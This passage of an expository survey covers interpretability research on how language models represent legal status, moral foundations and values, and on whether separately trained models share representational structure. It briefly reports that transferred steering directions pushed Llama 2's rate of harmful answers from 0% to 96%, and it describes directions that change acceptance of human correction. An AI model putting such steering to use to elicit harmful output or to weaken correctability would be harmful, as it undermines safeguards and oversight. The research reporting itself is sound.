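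A probe that tracks wording fails for the same reason. If it learned from ordinary passages that officers go with valid contracts and impostors with invalid ones, it can't separate these stories, because each mentions one officer and one impostor. A probe that tracks legal status ranks the first story above the other two, for an AUC of 1. A probe that tracks only whether the signer is the officer ranks the first story above the second but ties it with the third, for an AUC of 0.75. A probe that tracks only whether the statute is in force also has an AUC of 0.75.

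Even a perfect score leaves one alternative. A probe could count how many of the two conditions hold, without representing whether the county is bound. Exceptions in the law can separate these. A business may be bound by someone who has no authority if it led the other party to believe that the person had it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this ostensible authority. *LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning systems, includes such a case under Chinese law. A company dismisses a salesman but fails to recover its blank contracts, which bear the official seal, and he signs one the next day. The contract can bind the company, but some of the systems got this wrong because they put too much weight on his dismissal. (American courts generally don't apply this rule against governments, which is why the basic set uses a county.)

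Repeal also has exceptions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes transitional provisions in Korean law that preserve an earlier legal position for a period after the law changes. If such a provision kept section 12 in force until December and Chen signed in November, the county would be bound despite the repeal. A status probe should group this story and the salesman's with the valid contracts, while a probe that counts conditions would group them with the invalid ones. The researcher could then try the same probe on citizenship oaths, some administered by a real official and some by an actor.

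*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) applies a similar design to the behavior of AI agents in businesses, pairing situations where the agent receives the same request but is authorized in only one. The remaining step for hidden states is to steer them. If the model uses the contract's status, shifting its hidden states for the impostor story along the probe's direction, or along the mean difference between binding and non-binding stories, should lead the model to write that the county owes money for the buses while still describing Chen as an impostor. If the model instead describes Chen as the purchasing officer, the direction represents the signer's office, not the contract's status.

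## Moral categories: one sense of wrong, or several?

Moral wrong seems to depend less on enacted rules than legal status does. A legislature can void a contract by repealing a statute, but most people don't think it could make cruelty acceptable by permitting it. Psychologists disagree about whether moral wrong is one category or several. People may condemn a bully, a tax cheat, a traitor and a vandal who defaces a grave for the same reason or for four different ones. Several research groups have looked for evidence on this question in the hidden states of language models.

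### Foundations, harm and convention

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues developed Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several partly separate concerns, each of which evolved in response to a different problem. The theory has five foundations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Later versions add liberty and oppression. On this theory, people condemn a bully out of care, a tax cheat out of fairness, a traitor out of loyalty and a vandal out of a sense of sanctity.

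The theory also predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. Early surveys supported this split and linked it to political views. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that later research found the relations between foundations vary a good deal across societies. A language model without the split might therefore still resemble some human populations.

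The main rival is the theory of dyadic morality, in which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray propose that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as harming someone. A person outraged by the vandal would then have a victim in mind, such as the dead person's family.

Another dispute concerns the boundary of morality. Elliot Turiel's social domain theory separates moral violations from conventional ones. Hitting a classmate and calling a teacher by her first name may both break a school's rules. If the school allowed both, most children would say hitting was still wrong but using the first name was fine. Conventional wrongs fit Searle's formula, since using a first name counts as rude only in certain schools. On Turiel's account, moral wrongs don't depend on a local rule.

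### Five foundations compared with convention

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They started from a standard set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway, and had a language model write more until each category had over 200. Five categories each covered violations of one moral foundation, and a sixth contained only violations of convention. For each foundation, they took the mean difference between the hidden states for its scenarios and those for the conventional violations, which gave five directions at every layer.

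The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. They scored each post by its position along a direction. To compare two groups of posts, they calculated how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the scores in the other, and divided this by the typical spread within a group. If the scores in both groups are distributed the same way around their averages, the result is the difference between the averages in standard deviations.

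The directions carry over from invented scenarios to real posts, but weakly. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts on the foundation scored higher on average than the comparison posts, but the standardized distances ranged from only 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, these distances correspond to AUCs of about 0.55 and 0.69. Authority was the most separable foundation, with a median distance of 0.39, and loyalty the least, with 0.24. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the layer with the largest distance and left out layers where the order was reversed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the order was reversed at a third of the layers.

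Instruction tuning had uneven effects across models. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version at the base model's best layer. Tuning increased the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. It reduced the distances for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B and changed them very little in Llama-3.1-70B. The increases are more convincing than the decreases because this choice of layer favors the base model.

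Because the study used conventional violations as the control, it also suggests that models distinguish immoral acts from merely improper ones. However, the immoral acts were probably also more serious, as laughing at an amputee is compared with slurping soup, so a direction for severity would separate the two as well. The Reddit test doesn't settle this, because the paper describes the comparison posts as "Social Norm" posts in some places and as "non-moral" in others. Moral complaints are easier to distinguish from posts on no moral subject than from complaints about manners.

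Turiel's criterion suggests a better test. A researcher could write stories in which a pupil either hits a classmate or calls a teacher by her first name, at a school that either allows or forbids it. A direction for moral wrong should respond to the hitting whether or not the school allows it, while a direction for conventional wrong should respond to the use of the first name only when the school forbids it.

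### Steering toward a foundation

Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost in a straight line as the steering grew stronger. Random directions might often produce the same result. Most small steering changes shift a model's output roughly in proportion to their size, and a random direction would raise the score at about half the layers. The researchers searched every layer for a straight upward line and kept the steepest. The effects also varied greatly in size. At the strongest steering, the reported slopes imply a rise of about half a point in the instruction-tuned Mistral model but only 0.03 points in the base version.

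The 68 results also cover only the foundation the researchers were steering toward. If steering toward care raised the scores for loyalty and authority just as much, the direction would represent moral concern in general, or a tendency to give high ratings.

A second steering experiment avoids this problem. It used the direction from authority to care, which cancels out anything the two foundations have in common, and measured the effect on a separate questionnaire about values. Psychological research predicts six shifts, such as more benevolence and less conformity. Eight of the 14 models showed all six, but three showed at most two. Some of the six outcomes are averages of others, so they amount to fewer than six independent successes. Still, this is good evidence that some models use a distinction between care and authority.

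Sparse autoencoder features give some idea of what the directions contain. For four models, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features most similar to each direction, had GPT-5.1 describe them and had people check the descriptions. Some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. But the authority features in Llama-3.1-8B included one for company organization charts and one for job titles such as *assistant professor*. These two concern authority as a subject and have little to do with whether defying it is wrong.

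### Six probes and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how similar the directions for different moral foundations are. The main experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 1.5 billion weights. A language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation at each of 16 layers and calculated the cosines between the probes' directions. The cosines would all be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector of moral content, and close to 0 if it had six unrelated detectors.

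The average was about 0.26. To interpret this figure, suppose that each foundation's direction *w*ₖ combines a part *m* that all six share with a part *s*ₖ of its own. Let *m* and all the *s*ₖ have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another:

*w*ₖ = √0.26 · *m* + √0.74 · *s*ₖ

The cosine between any two directions is then 0.26. By squared length, about a quarter of each direction is common to all the foundations and three quarters is specific to one. Some of the specific part is noise, because 32 training pairs give only a rough estimate of a direction in 2,048 dimensions.

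Reblitz-Richardson compared this with six probes for non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (such as formality), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, but it rose to 0.53 when the non-moral concepts all shared one pool of neutral sentences.

Simple arithmetic can produce a jump of this size. Suppose each direction is the average hidden state for a concept minus the average for some neutral sentences, and these averages are unrelated and equally long. If each concept has its own neutral sentences, the cosine between two directions is 0. If both subtract the same neutral average, half of each direction's squared length comes from that average, so the cosine is 0.5.

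The moral probes each had their own neutral sentences, so shared neutral sentences can't explain their 0.26. The moral sentences must have something else in common, but the comparison with non-moral concepts can't show what it is, because there is little reason to expect concepts like tense and grammaticality to have anything in common. Six sports would be a fairer comparison, because sentences about tennis and rowing probably share something that their neutral counterparts lack. Apart from morality, the most obvious thing the moral sentences could share is emotion, since they tend to be more upsetting or inspiring than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a control using emotional but non-moral sentences, but did not run it.

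The shared part forms early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, while the probes' accuracy stayed around 97%. This pattern would fit a model that first learned to detect moral or emotional content in general and then gradually learned to tell its kinds apart. But some of the early rise may just reflect less noise, because a probe that barely works has an almost random direction.

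Some evidence suggests that the specific parts have moral content. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on 300 dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Averaged over layers, 9.1% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 3.9% for pairs of foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. The paper suggests that most of the remainder represents moral conflict itself. But the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements, so much of the remainder could reflect that difference in style.

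The directions were less consistent when the sentences came from a different source. In a larger OLMo-2 model, Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them from 30 of the standard scenarios, five per foundation. For each foundation, the cosine between this direction and the one from the study's own sentences was only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the study's own sentences had an average cosine of 0.41. A direction therefore seems to depend more on the source of the sentences than on the foundation they concern, although noise must account for part of the difference because each foundation had only five scenarios.

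### The missing split

Neither study found the predicted division into individualizing and binding foundations. Yu and colleagues compared pairs of foundations by measuring how well the direction from one to the other separated the Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with distances of only 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was distinct from the other four foundations in 12. Most of the models therefore had roughly three groups: care, sanctity, and a middle group of fairness, loyalty and authority. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions". Even if all five foundations differ from a control, they may not all differ from one another.

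Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions within the predicted groups were more similar than directions across them. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways. The predicted grouping therefore had a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10. In OLMo-2 1B it was between 0.40 and 0.80.

The test could never have reached significance, so its failure to do so is weak evidence against the split. The cosines themselves are more useful, and the paper lists all 15 for layer 7. Pairs within the predicted groups average 0.265 and pairs across them average 0.260, so there is practically no split at that layer.

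The two papers seem to disagree about care and sanctity. Yu and colleagues found both foundations relatively isolated, whereas Reblitz-Richardson reports that a clustering method grouped them together at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. But a clustering method has to assign every foundation to a group, and it may put two outliers together just because both are far from everything else. At layer 7, care and sanctity do have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair at that layer, and fairness is closer to authority than to care, as in most of the 14 models.

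Any remaining differences could come from the design of the studies.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, half of them instruction-tuned | Three base models with about 1.5 to 7 billion weights |
| Foundations | Five | Six, including liberty |
| Texts compared | Reddit posts | Sentences by a language model |
| Contrast | One foundation against another | Each foundation against neutral sentences |
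| Hidden state | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Measure | How well a direction separates posts, at the best layer | Cosines between probe directions, layer by layer |

The choice of method alone can greatly change how similar the moral foundations appear. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between foundations was 0.22 for probes and 0.41 for mean differences from the same sentences. Mean differences include traits that correlate with the concept, such as formality in the case of judges, which a probe can discount.

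The choice of texts also affects how similar the foundations appear. On Reddit, complaints about disloyalty and disobedience may both come up in political arguments, which would bring the loyalty and authority foundations closer together regardless of what a model has learned about morality. At layer 7 of the OLMo model, liberty and authority have one of the highest cosines, 0.32, although the theory puts them in different groups and they often lead to opposite judgments. Shared subject matter could explain this too, since sentences about oppression and rebellion both tend to involve rulers and the people under them.

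### Comparison with human judgments

People also judge some acts to be worse than others within the same category. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used a large collection of human judgments about everyday actions to test whether 23 open models reflect such differences. They divided each of the five original foundations into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, which gave ten categories. For each category, they averaged the hidden states for its highest-rated actions to make a prototype. They then checked whether actions with higher human ratings lay closer to the prototype. Even at each model's best layer, the rank correlation averaged only 0.37, and it did not exceed 0.55 for any of the 230 combinations of model and category.

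Li and colleagues call the human rating "typicality", but it combines how good or bad an annotator judged the action to be with a rating of agreement, which is closer to severity. An insult may be a more typical harm than a massacre, though it is less severe. Each judgment also came from a single annotator, so the ratings are noisy. If two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.5, even a model that perfectly captured what annotators have in common could only reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with one annotator's ratings. The match between models and people does seem weak, but problems with the ratings probably explain some of the weakness.

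Comparing virtues with vices is more informative. If a model organized actions mainly by right and wrong, the prototypes for a virtue and its opposite should point in opposite directions. They did for sanctity and degradation, with an average cosine of −0.75, and less strongly for loyalty and betrayal (−0.56) and for fairness and cheating (−0.29). But the average was positive for care and harm (0.31) and for authority and subversion (0.65). Obeying a teacher and defying one are morally opposite but concern the same subject, so these models seem to represent authority more as a subject than as a moral standard. Even the result for sanctity may partly reflect subject matter, since prayer and drug use have little in common apart from being labeled as sanctity and degradation.

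Li and colleagues also trained four models with a standard method that rewards preferred answers. The models' accuracy on human moral judgments quickly reached 69% to 78%, but the similarity between their hidden states and the human ratings hardly changed. Training the hidden states directly raised this similarity from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the answers only modestly. A model may therefore give human-like moral judgments without arranging moral categories as people do.

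### Schwartz's values and concrete events

Some researchers start from values instead of wrongs. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory sorts ten basic values, such as security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction, into four groups. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for each value.

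The choice of examples can easily determine what a probe learns. Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for texts that did or did not express *security*. The positive examples were full of words such as *digital*, *online* and *financial*, which the negative ones lacked, so a probe trained on them could easily have learned about computer passwords instead of the value. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive example so that the people in it acted on the opposite value in the same situation. Before this change, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive examples were missing from the most frequent words in the negative examples. Afterwards, 8 were. Even so, in a Llama 3 model, the direction for benevolence mainly promoted forms of *volunteer*, though benevolence covers much more than volunteering.

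In a middle layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, values that Schwartz's theory groups together had similar directions, so the model seems to reflect part of the theory's structure. But security and self-direction, which the theory treats as opposed, also had similar directions. Perhaps the value directions share a common part, as the moral ones do. This could happen if, for example, the positive examples all describe people acting on firm principles.

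If these directions tracked only vocabulary, they should fail on texts that express a value without naming it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten values they chose, including equality, integrity, patriotism and curiosity. They trained probes on abstract explanations of each value and applied them to stories about concrete events and to reasoning about decisions. A story about curiosity, for example, might describe children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, stories about a value generally scored higher on that value's probe than stories about other values did.

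This is some of the best evidence that a direction can represent more than the name of a value. However, GPT-4o wrote many of the stories and supplied the ratings used to train the probes, so the stories may contain stock images that GPT-4o associates with each value. The list of values also includes satiety and rest, which are hardly moral, so the ability to recognize an abstract value in a concrete story isn't specific to morality.

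Steering changed the models' decisions and their judgments about concrete events, but not their judgments about whether an abstract passage concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the model. A simpler explanation is that the models were already certain about nearly all the abstract passages, whereas the researchers had removed the clear-cut cases from the concrete tests. Steering that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 would raise one of 0.99 only to 0.996, in line with Shafran and Geva's formula.

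### Emotion, harm and the choice of labels

The models studied here distinguish more than one sense of wrong. Steering from authority to care had the predicted effects in more than half of the models tested, and each dilemma overlapped most with the foundations it involved. Most models also represented care and sanctity separately. The evidence that they represent loyalty and authority separately is much weaker.

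General emotional charge could still explain what the foundations have in common. Yu and colleagues checked their scenarios with a program that scores the sentiment of words, and found that the moral scenarios were not consistently more negative than the conventional violations. But strongly positive and strongly negative sentences can average out to zero, so the spread of the scores is a better guide. It was 0.21 to 0.31 for the five foundations and 0.13 for the conventional violations. The moral scenarios therefore seem to have contained more emotional language of both kinds, which could help a model distinguish them from the conventional violations without any concept of morality.

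The separation between foundations is also weaker evidence against the harm theory than it looks. Yu and colleagues conclude that it supports theories with several foundations, but caution in an appendix that their findings on how the foundations relate do not directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human morality. The caution is justified because texts about betrayal and desecration differ in subject, so a model could separate them even if people condemn both for the harm they see in them. Similarly, a model can tell restaurant reviews from film reviews even if both rate the reviewer's enjoyment. A better test would use human ratings of how wrong and how harmful many acts are, and check whether the foundation directions help predict wrongness among acts rated equally harmful.

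The number of categories comes largely from the researchers. Training six probes on six sets of labels produces six directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that the six moral directions spanned five dimensions after their average was subtracted, but six random directions do the same. The autoencoder features have the same problem, because Yu and colleagues selected them for their similarity to the foundation directions and gave GPT-5.1 the theory's categories as the options for a moral label.

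Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the hidden states for moral sentences without using the labels. The best match with the foundations at any layer scored 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. A probe can therefore find the foundations in the model, but they are not the main way its hidden states for moral sentences differ. Probes might do as well with other schemes. For example, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues divide morality into seven kinds of cooperation, and probes trained on those labels would probably find a direction for each in the same models.

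## Do separately trained models share the same structure?

Several findings in the earlier sections held in more than one model. The scale of a role formed an axis in four models, probes for trade-secret factors worked in three, and steering toward a moral foundation raised its score in nearly all of 14. Repeated success with the same labels does not show that the models share the same structure, because researchers could find a direction for *judge* in both Llama and Qwen even if the two models related judges to other concepts quite differently.

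Two models can agree about a concept, such as *judge*, in three ways. They share a label if separate probes trained on each model can tell judges from other people. They share relations if the same items are close together, and the same items far apart, in both models. A direction transfers if, for example, the *judge* direction from Llama can be converted into Qwen's coordinates and then used to detect judges in Qwen or steer its output.

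Sharing a label is the weakest kind of agreement between models, because two models can both separate the same groups but relate them differently. For example, a model that placed judges close to priests because both wear robes could still pass a test for shared labels, as long as it kept the two groups separate.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two models by computing the distance between every two items in each model and correlating the two lists of distances. The models' hidden states can have different lengths and coordinates, because only the distances are compared. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the lists of weights that models store for 20,000 tokens, using cosines instead of distances. The correlations were high among most models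 of the same family, such as the various sizes of GPT-2, but low among the Gemma 2 models.

Suppose models A and B have the following distances between *judge*, *defendant*, *oak* and *iron*:

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge–defendant | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| oak–iron | 0.60 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 |
| judge–iron | 0.80 | 3 | 0.90 | 5 |
| defendant–oak | 0.85 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 |
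| judge–oak | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 |
| defendant–iron | 0.95 | 6 | 0.95 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 2 for one pair and by 1 for two others, so the squared differences add up to 6. The rank correlation is therefore

1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.83

A second measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, takes the *k* closest items to each item in each model and calculates the average share that the two models have in common. With *k* = 1 the overlap here is perfect, because *judge* and *defendant* are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and so are *oak* and *iron*.

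These scores show only that both models separate legal roles from natural things. If the researcher swaps *judge* with *defendant* and *oak* with *iron* in model B, the correlation is still 0.83, so it does not depend on how the models distinguish a judge from a defendant. Of the 24 ways to match A's four words with B's, 8 give a perfect overlap. One of these pairs *judge* with *oak* and *defendant* with *iron*, and its rank correlation is 0.89, higher than for the correct matching. A real study needs many more items, including several from the same category.

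The third common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher subtracts the average hidden state in each model and makes a table of the dot products between every two items. If *K* and *L* are the tables for the two models, CKA is the cosine between them:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA equals 1 if the tables are proportional. It gives more weight to items with large hidden states than a rank correlation does, and a few very large coordinates can dominate the result.

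Rotating all of a model's hidden states leaves CKA and the distances unchanged, so these measures can't be used to tell whether individual neurons or coordinates match. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* by matching each coordinate in one model with its most correlated coordinate in another, then checking the match on new sentences. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was positive in every pair, so individual coordinates match slightly better than randomly rotated ones. But the difference is so small that a researcher who finds a *judge* coordinate in one model shouldn't expect to find a matching one in another.

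### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even across different architectures and between text and images, because the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared language models with image models on pictures and their captions, and found that nearest-neighbour overlap, the extent to which two models place the same items closest together, rose with the language model's ability.

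The most influential criticism concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide and deep networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. A simple calculation gives the size of the effect of width. Suppose two models assign *n* texts entirely random hidden states with *d* coordinates each, and each coordinate has variance 1. Every text still has a large dot product with itself, about *d*, in both tables. These diagonal entries contribute about *nd*² to the top of the CKA formula, while the other entries tend to cancel. Each sum on the bottom is about *nd*² + *n*²*d*, so CKA is roughly

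*nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*d* + *n*)

With 1,024 texts and 4,096 coordinates, two models with nothing in common would score about 0.8. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected because its chance level is only *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts.

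Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, the reported match is the highest of 768 scores.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and reran the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If that threshold is 0.80 and the raw score is 0.85, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

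They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The remaining correlation of 0.45 still weakly supports global convergence, though they found no systematic rise in the calibrated scores.

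A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes what this contrast means. It points out that nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways, since it is local and also ignores exact distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example above, both models link *judge* to *defendant* and *oak* to *iron*. Model A then joins the two pairs through *judge* and *iron*, and model B through *defendant* and *oak*, so the models share two of three links. On this measure, agreement between language and image models still rose with ability after calibration.

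They then required the distances to match as well. They weighted each shared link by the ratio of the smaller distance to the larger, raised to the power 1/τ. For example, if *judge* and *defendant* are 0.3 apart in model A and 0.5 apart in model B, their link has a weight of 0.6 when τ is 1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. As τ fell, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. The lowest values of τ are too strict to mean much, because at τ = 0.0001 even a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to almost zero. But the overall pattern supports their conclusion that models converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

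Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They propose that each item has a small set of attributes, and that its hidden state is roughly the sum of the directions for those attributes. For example, the hidden states for *judge* and *magistrate* might both combine directions for person, court and authority. In two models that learn the same attributes, the same items would then have the most in common, but the distances between items could differ because one model may give more weight to court and the other to person. In support, they found that sparse autoencoder features usually matched better across models than the hidden states they came from. The improvement was clearest between text and image models, and there were a few exceptions among models of the same type.

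Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Agreement fell almost linearly as 1/√*f* rose, where *f* is a word's frequency. This is the pattern sampling error would produce, so a word that appears a quarter as often would have twice the error. Two models may therefore disagree more about *usufruct* than about *judge* simply because *usufruct* is rarer in their training data.

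Much of this dispute concerns photographs and captions, which limits its relevance to legal and social concepts. For example, a photograph of someone wearing a robe in a courtroom can't show whether the Senate confirmed them as a judge.

### What untrained models have in common

Models also resemble one another because their designs are similar. Nearly all language models process text through a stack of layers, in which each token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens. Even with random weights, such a network tends to produce similar hidden states for texts with similar words.

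Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions. They argue that training drives models apart from a shared starting point, which is the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis suggests.

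However, much of the second number may be due to the numbers of coordinates and problems. The formula above gives a CKA of 0.79 for random hidden states with 3,000 coordinates and 800 problems. Training often produces a few very large coordinates, which lower this chance level by reducing the number of directions that substantially affect CKA. If this happens, CKA can fall during training even as models come to share more structure.

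CKA can be misleading when the word list is small. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a smaller study, reports a CKA of about 0.01 between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, compared with 0.81 for untrained copies. But the word list had only 24 pairs, and the hidden states have about 800 coordinates, so unrelated noise would score roughly 0.95. Nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06).

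Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't resolve the conflict, though, because in Usama and Chang's study it was also higher for untrained models (0.592, against 0.435 for trained ones). Chance level is below 0.01, so the untrained models must have had something in common. The choice of texts may explain the conflict. Problems from the same benchmark share a format and many words, which even a random network can pick up. Cárdenas Piepereit used words that were related in meaning but looked different, such as synonyms, so a random network had few surface similarities to detect. A comparison of legal concepts therefore needs an untrained control on the same texts, particularly if the passages about contracts all use similar wording.

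Even genuine agreement between trained models may reflect shared topics more than shared meanings. In the middle layers of three of Cárdenas Piepereit's four models, synonyms weren't significantly closer together than random pairs of words. Words that were only associated did better on this comparison in two of the models. A model could likewise place *judge* near *courtroom* because the two words appear in the same articles.

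Also, even if models represent a text similarly, they may not use that representation in the same way. In the models Usama and Chang compared, CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. They take this to mean that models encode inputs similarly but compute their answers differently. They may be right, but elsewhere the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

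### Moving a direction between models

A transfer test checks whether a direction found in one model also works in another. The researcher runs both models on the same texts and fits a linear map, a table of weights that converts the first model's hidden states into the second's. She then uses the same map to convert the *judge* direction.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred steering directions for eleven concepts among three chat models. Steering Llama 2 with its own harmfulness direction raised its share of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and steering it with the direction converted from Qwen2 or Llama 3.1 produced the same increase.

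For the main experiment, however, they fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept, which can guarantee success. Suppose the map *T* converts Llama's hidden state for each of these texts exactly into Qwen's hidden state for the same text. Because *T* is linear, it also converts Llama's averages for the positive and negative texts into Qwen's, and therefore Llama's mean difference into Qwen's. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, such an exact fit is nearly always possible, even for models with nothing in common. It would work even if they paired each positive text in Llama with a random positive text in Qwen.

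The results for the seven concepts steered by mean differences look like this kind of fit. For example, Llama 2's probability of choosing the answer that accepts human correction rose from 63.80% to 91.20% with its own direction, and to 91.36% and 91.41% with directions from the other two models. Huang and colleagues also report that maps fitted on the texts for one concept worked for others, which is better evidence of shared structure.

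Sadeghi and Becker's November 2026 study avoids the problem by fitting the maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. It also uses different rules for steering directions and probes. A steering direction is a change in the hidden state, so the map from A to B converts it directly. A probe reads a hidden state, so the researcher has to convert B's hidden state back into A's coordinates before applying A's probe. If *M* is the map from B to A and *w* is A's probe, the score is

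*w* · (*M* *h*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*

and the converted probe is *M*ᵀ*w*, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose B holds the same two coordinates as A, but with the second twice as large. A push of (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 2) in B, because B needs a bigger change for the same effect. A probe of (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), because B's second coordinate would otherwise count double.

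Sadeghi and Becker converted directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another, testing all six ordered pairs of three models from different families. Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probe had. For example, if the target model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, a converted probe that keeps 85% of the advantage has an AUC of 0.90. Converted mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

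These results suggest that models are more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is mixed. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that the researchers had set in advance. The AUC also overstates how well the probes transferred, because two good probes can have similar AUCs even if one separates the classes much better. On a measure of separation, the converted probes kept 65% to 79%, and still did better than steering in nine cases. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in neutral texts but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so some of the steering effect may have been lost because the maps were inaccurate.

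*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that transfer reflects shared relations. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it can succeed only to the extent that the words are arranged similarly in both models, whereas a general linear map can also stretch and skew the space to make up for differences.

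The researchers rotated a direction from one model into another and compared its side effects in steering with those of the second model's own direction. For example, steering a model toward *dog* should also raise *puppy* more than *carburetor*. Across 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, the two sets of side effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 in the late layers. The best general map reached 0.78, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words reached about zero.

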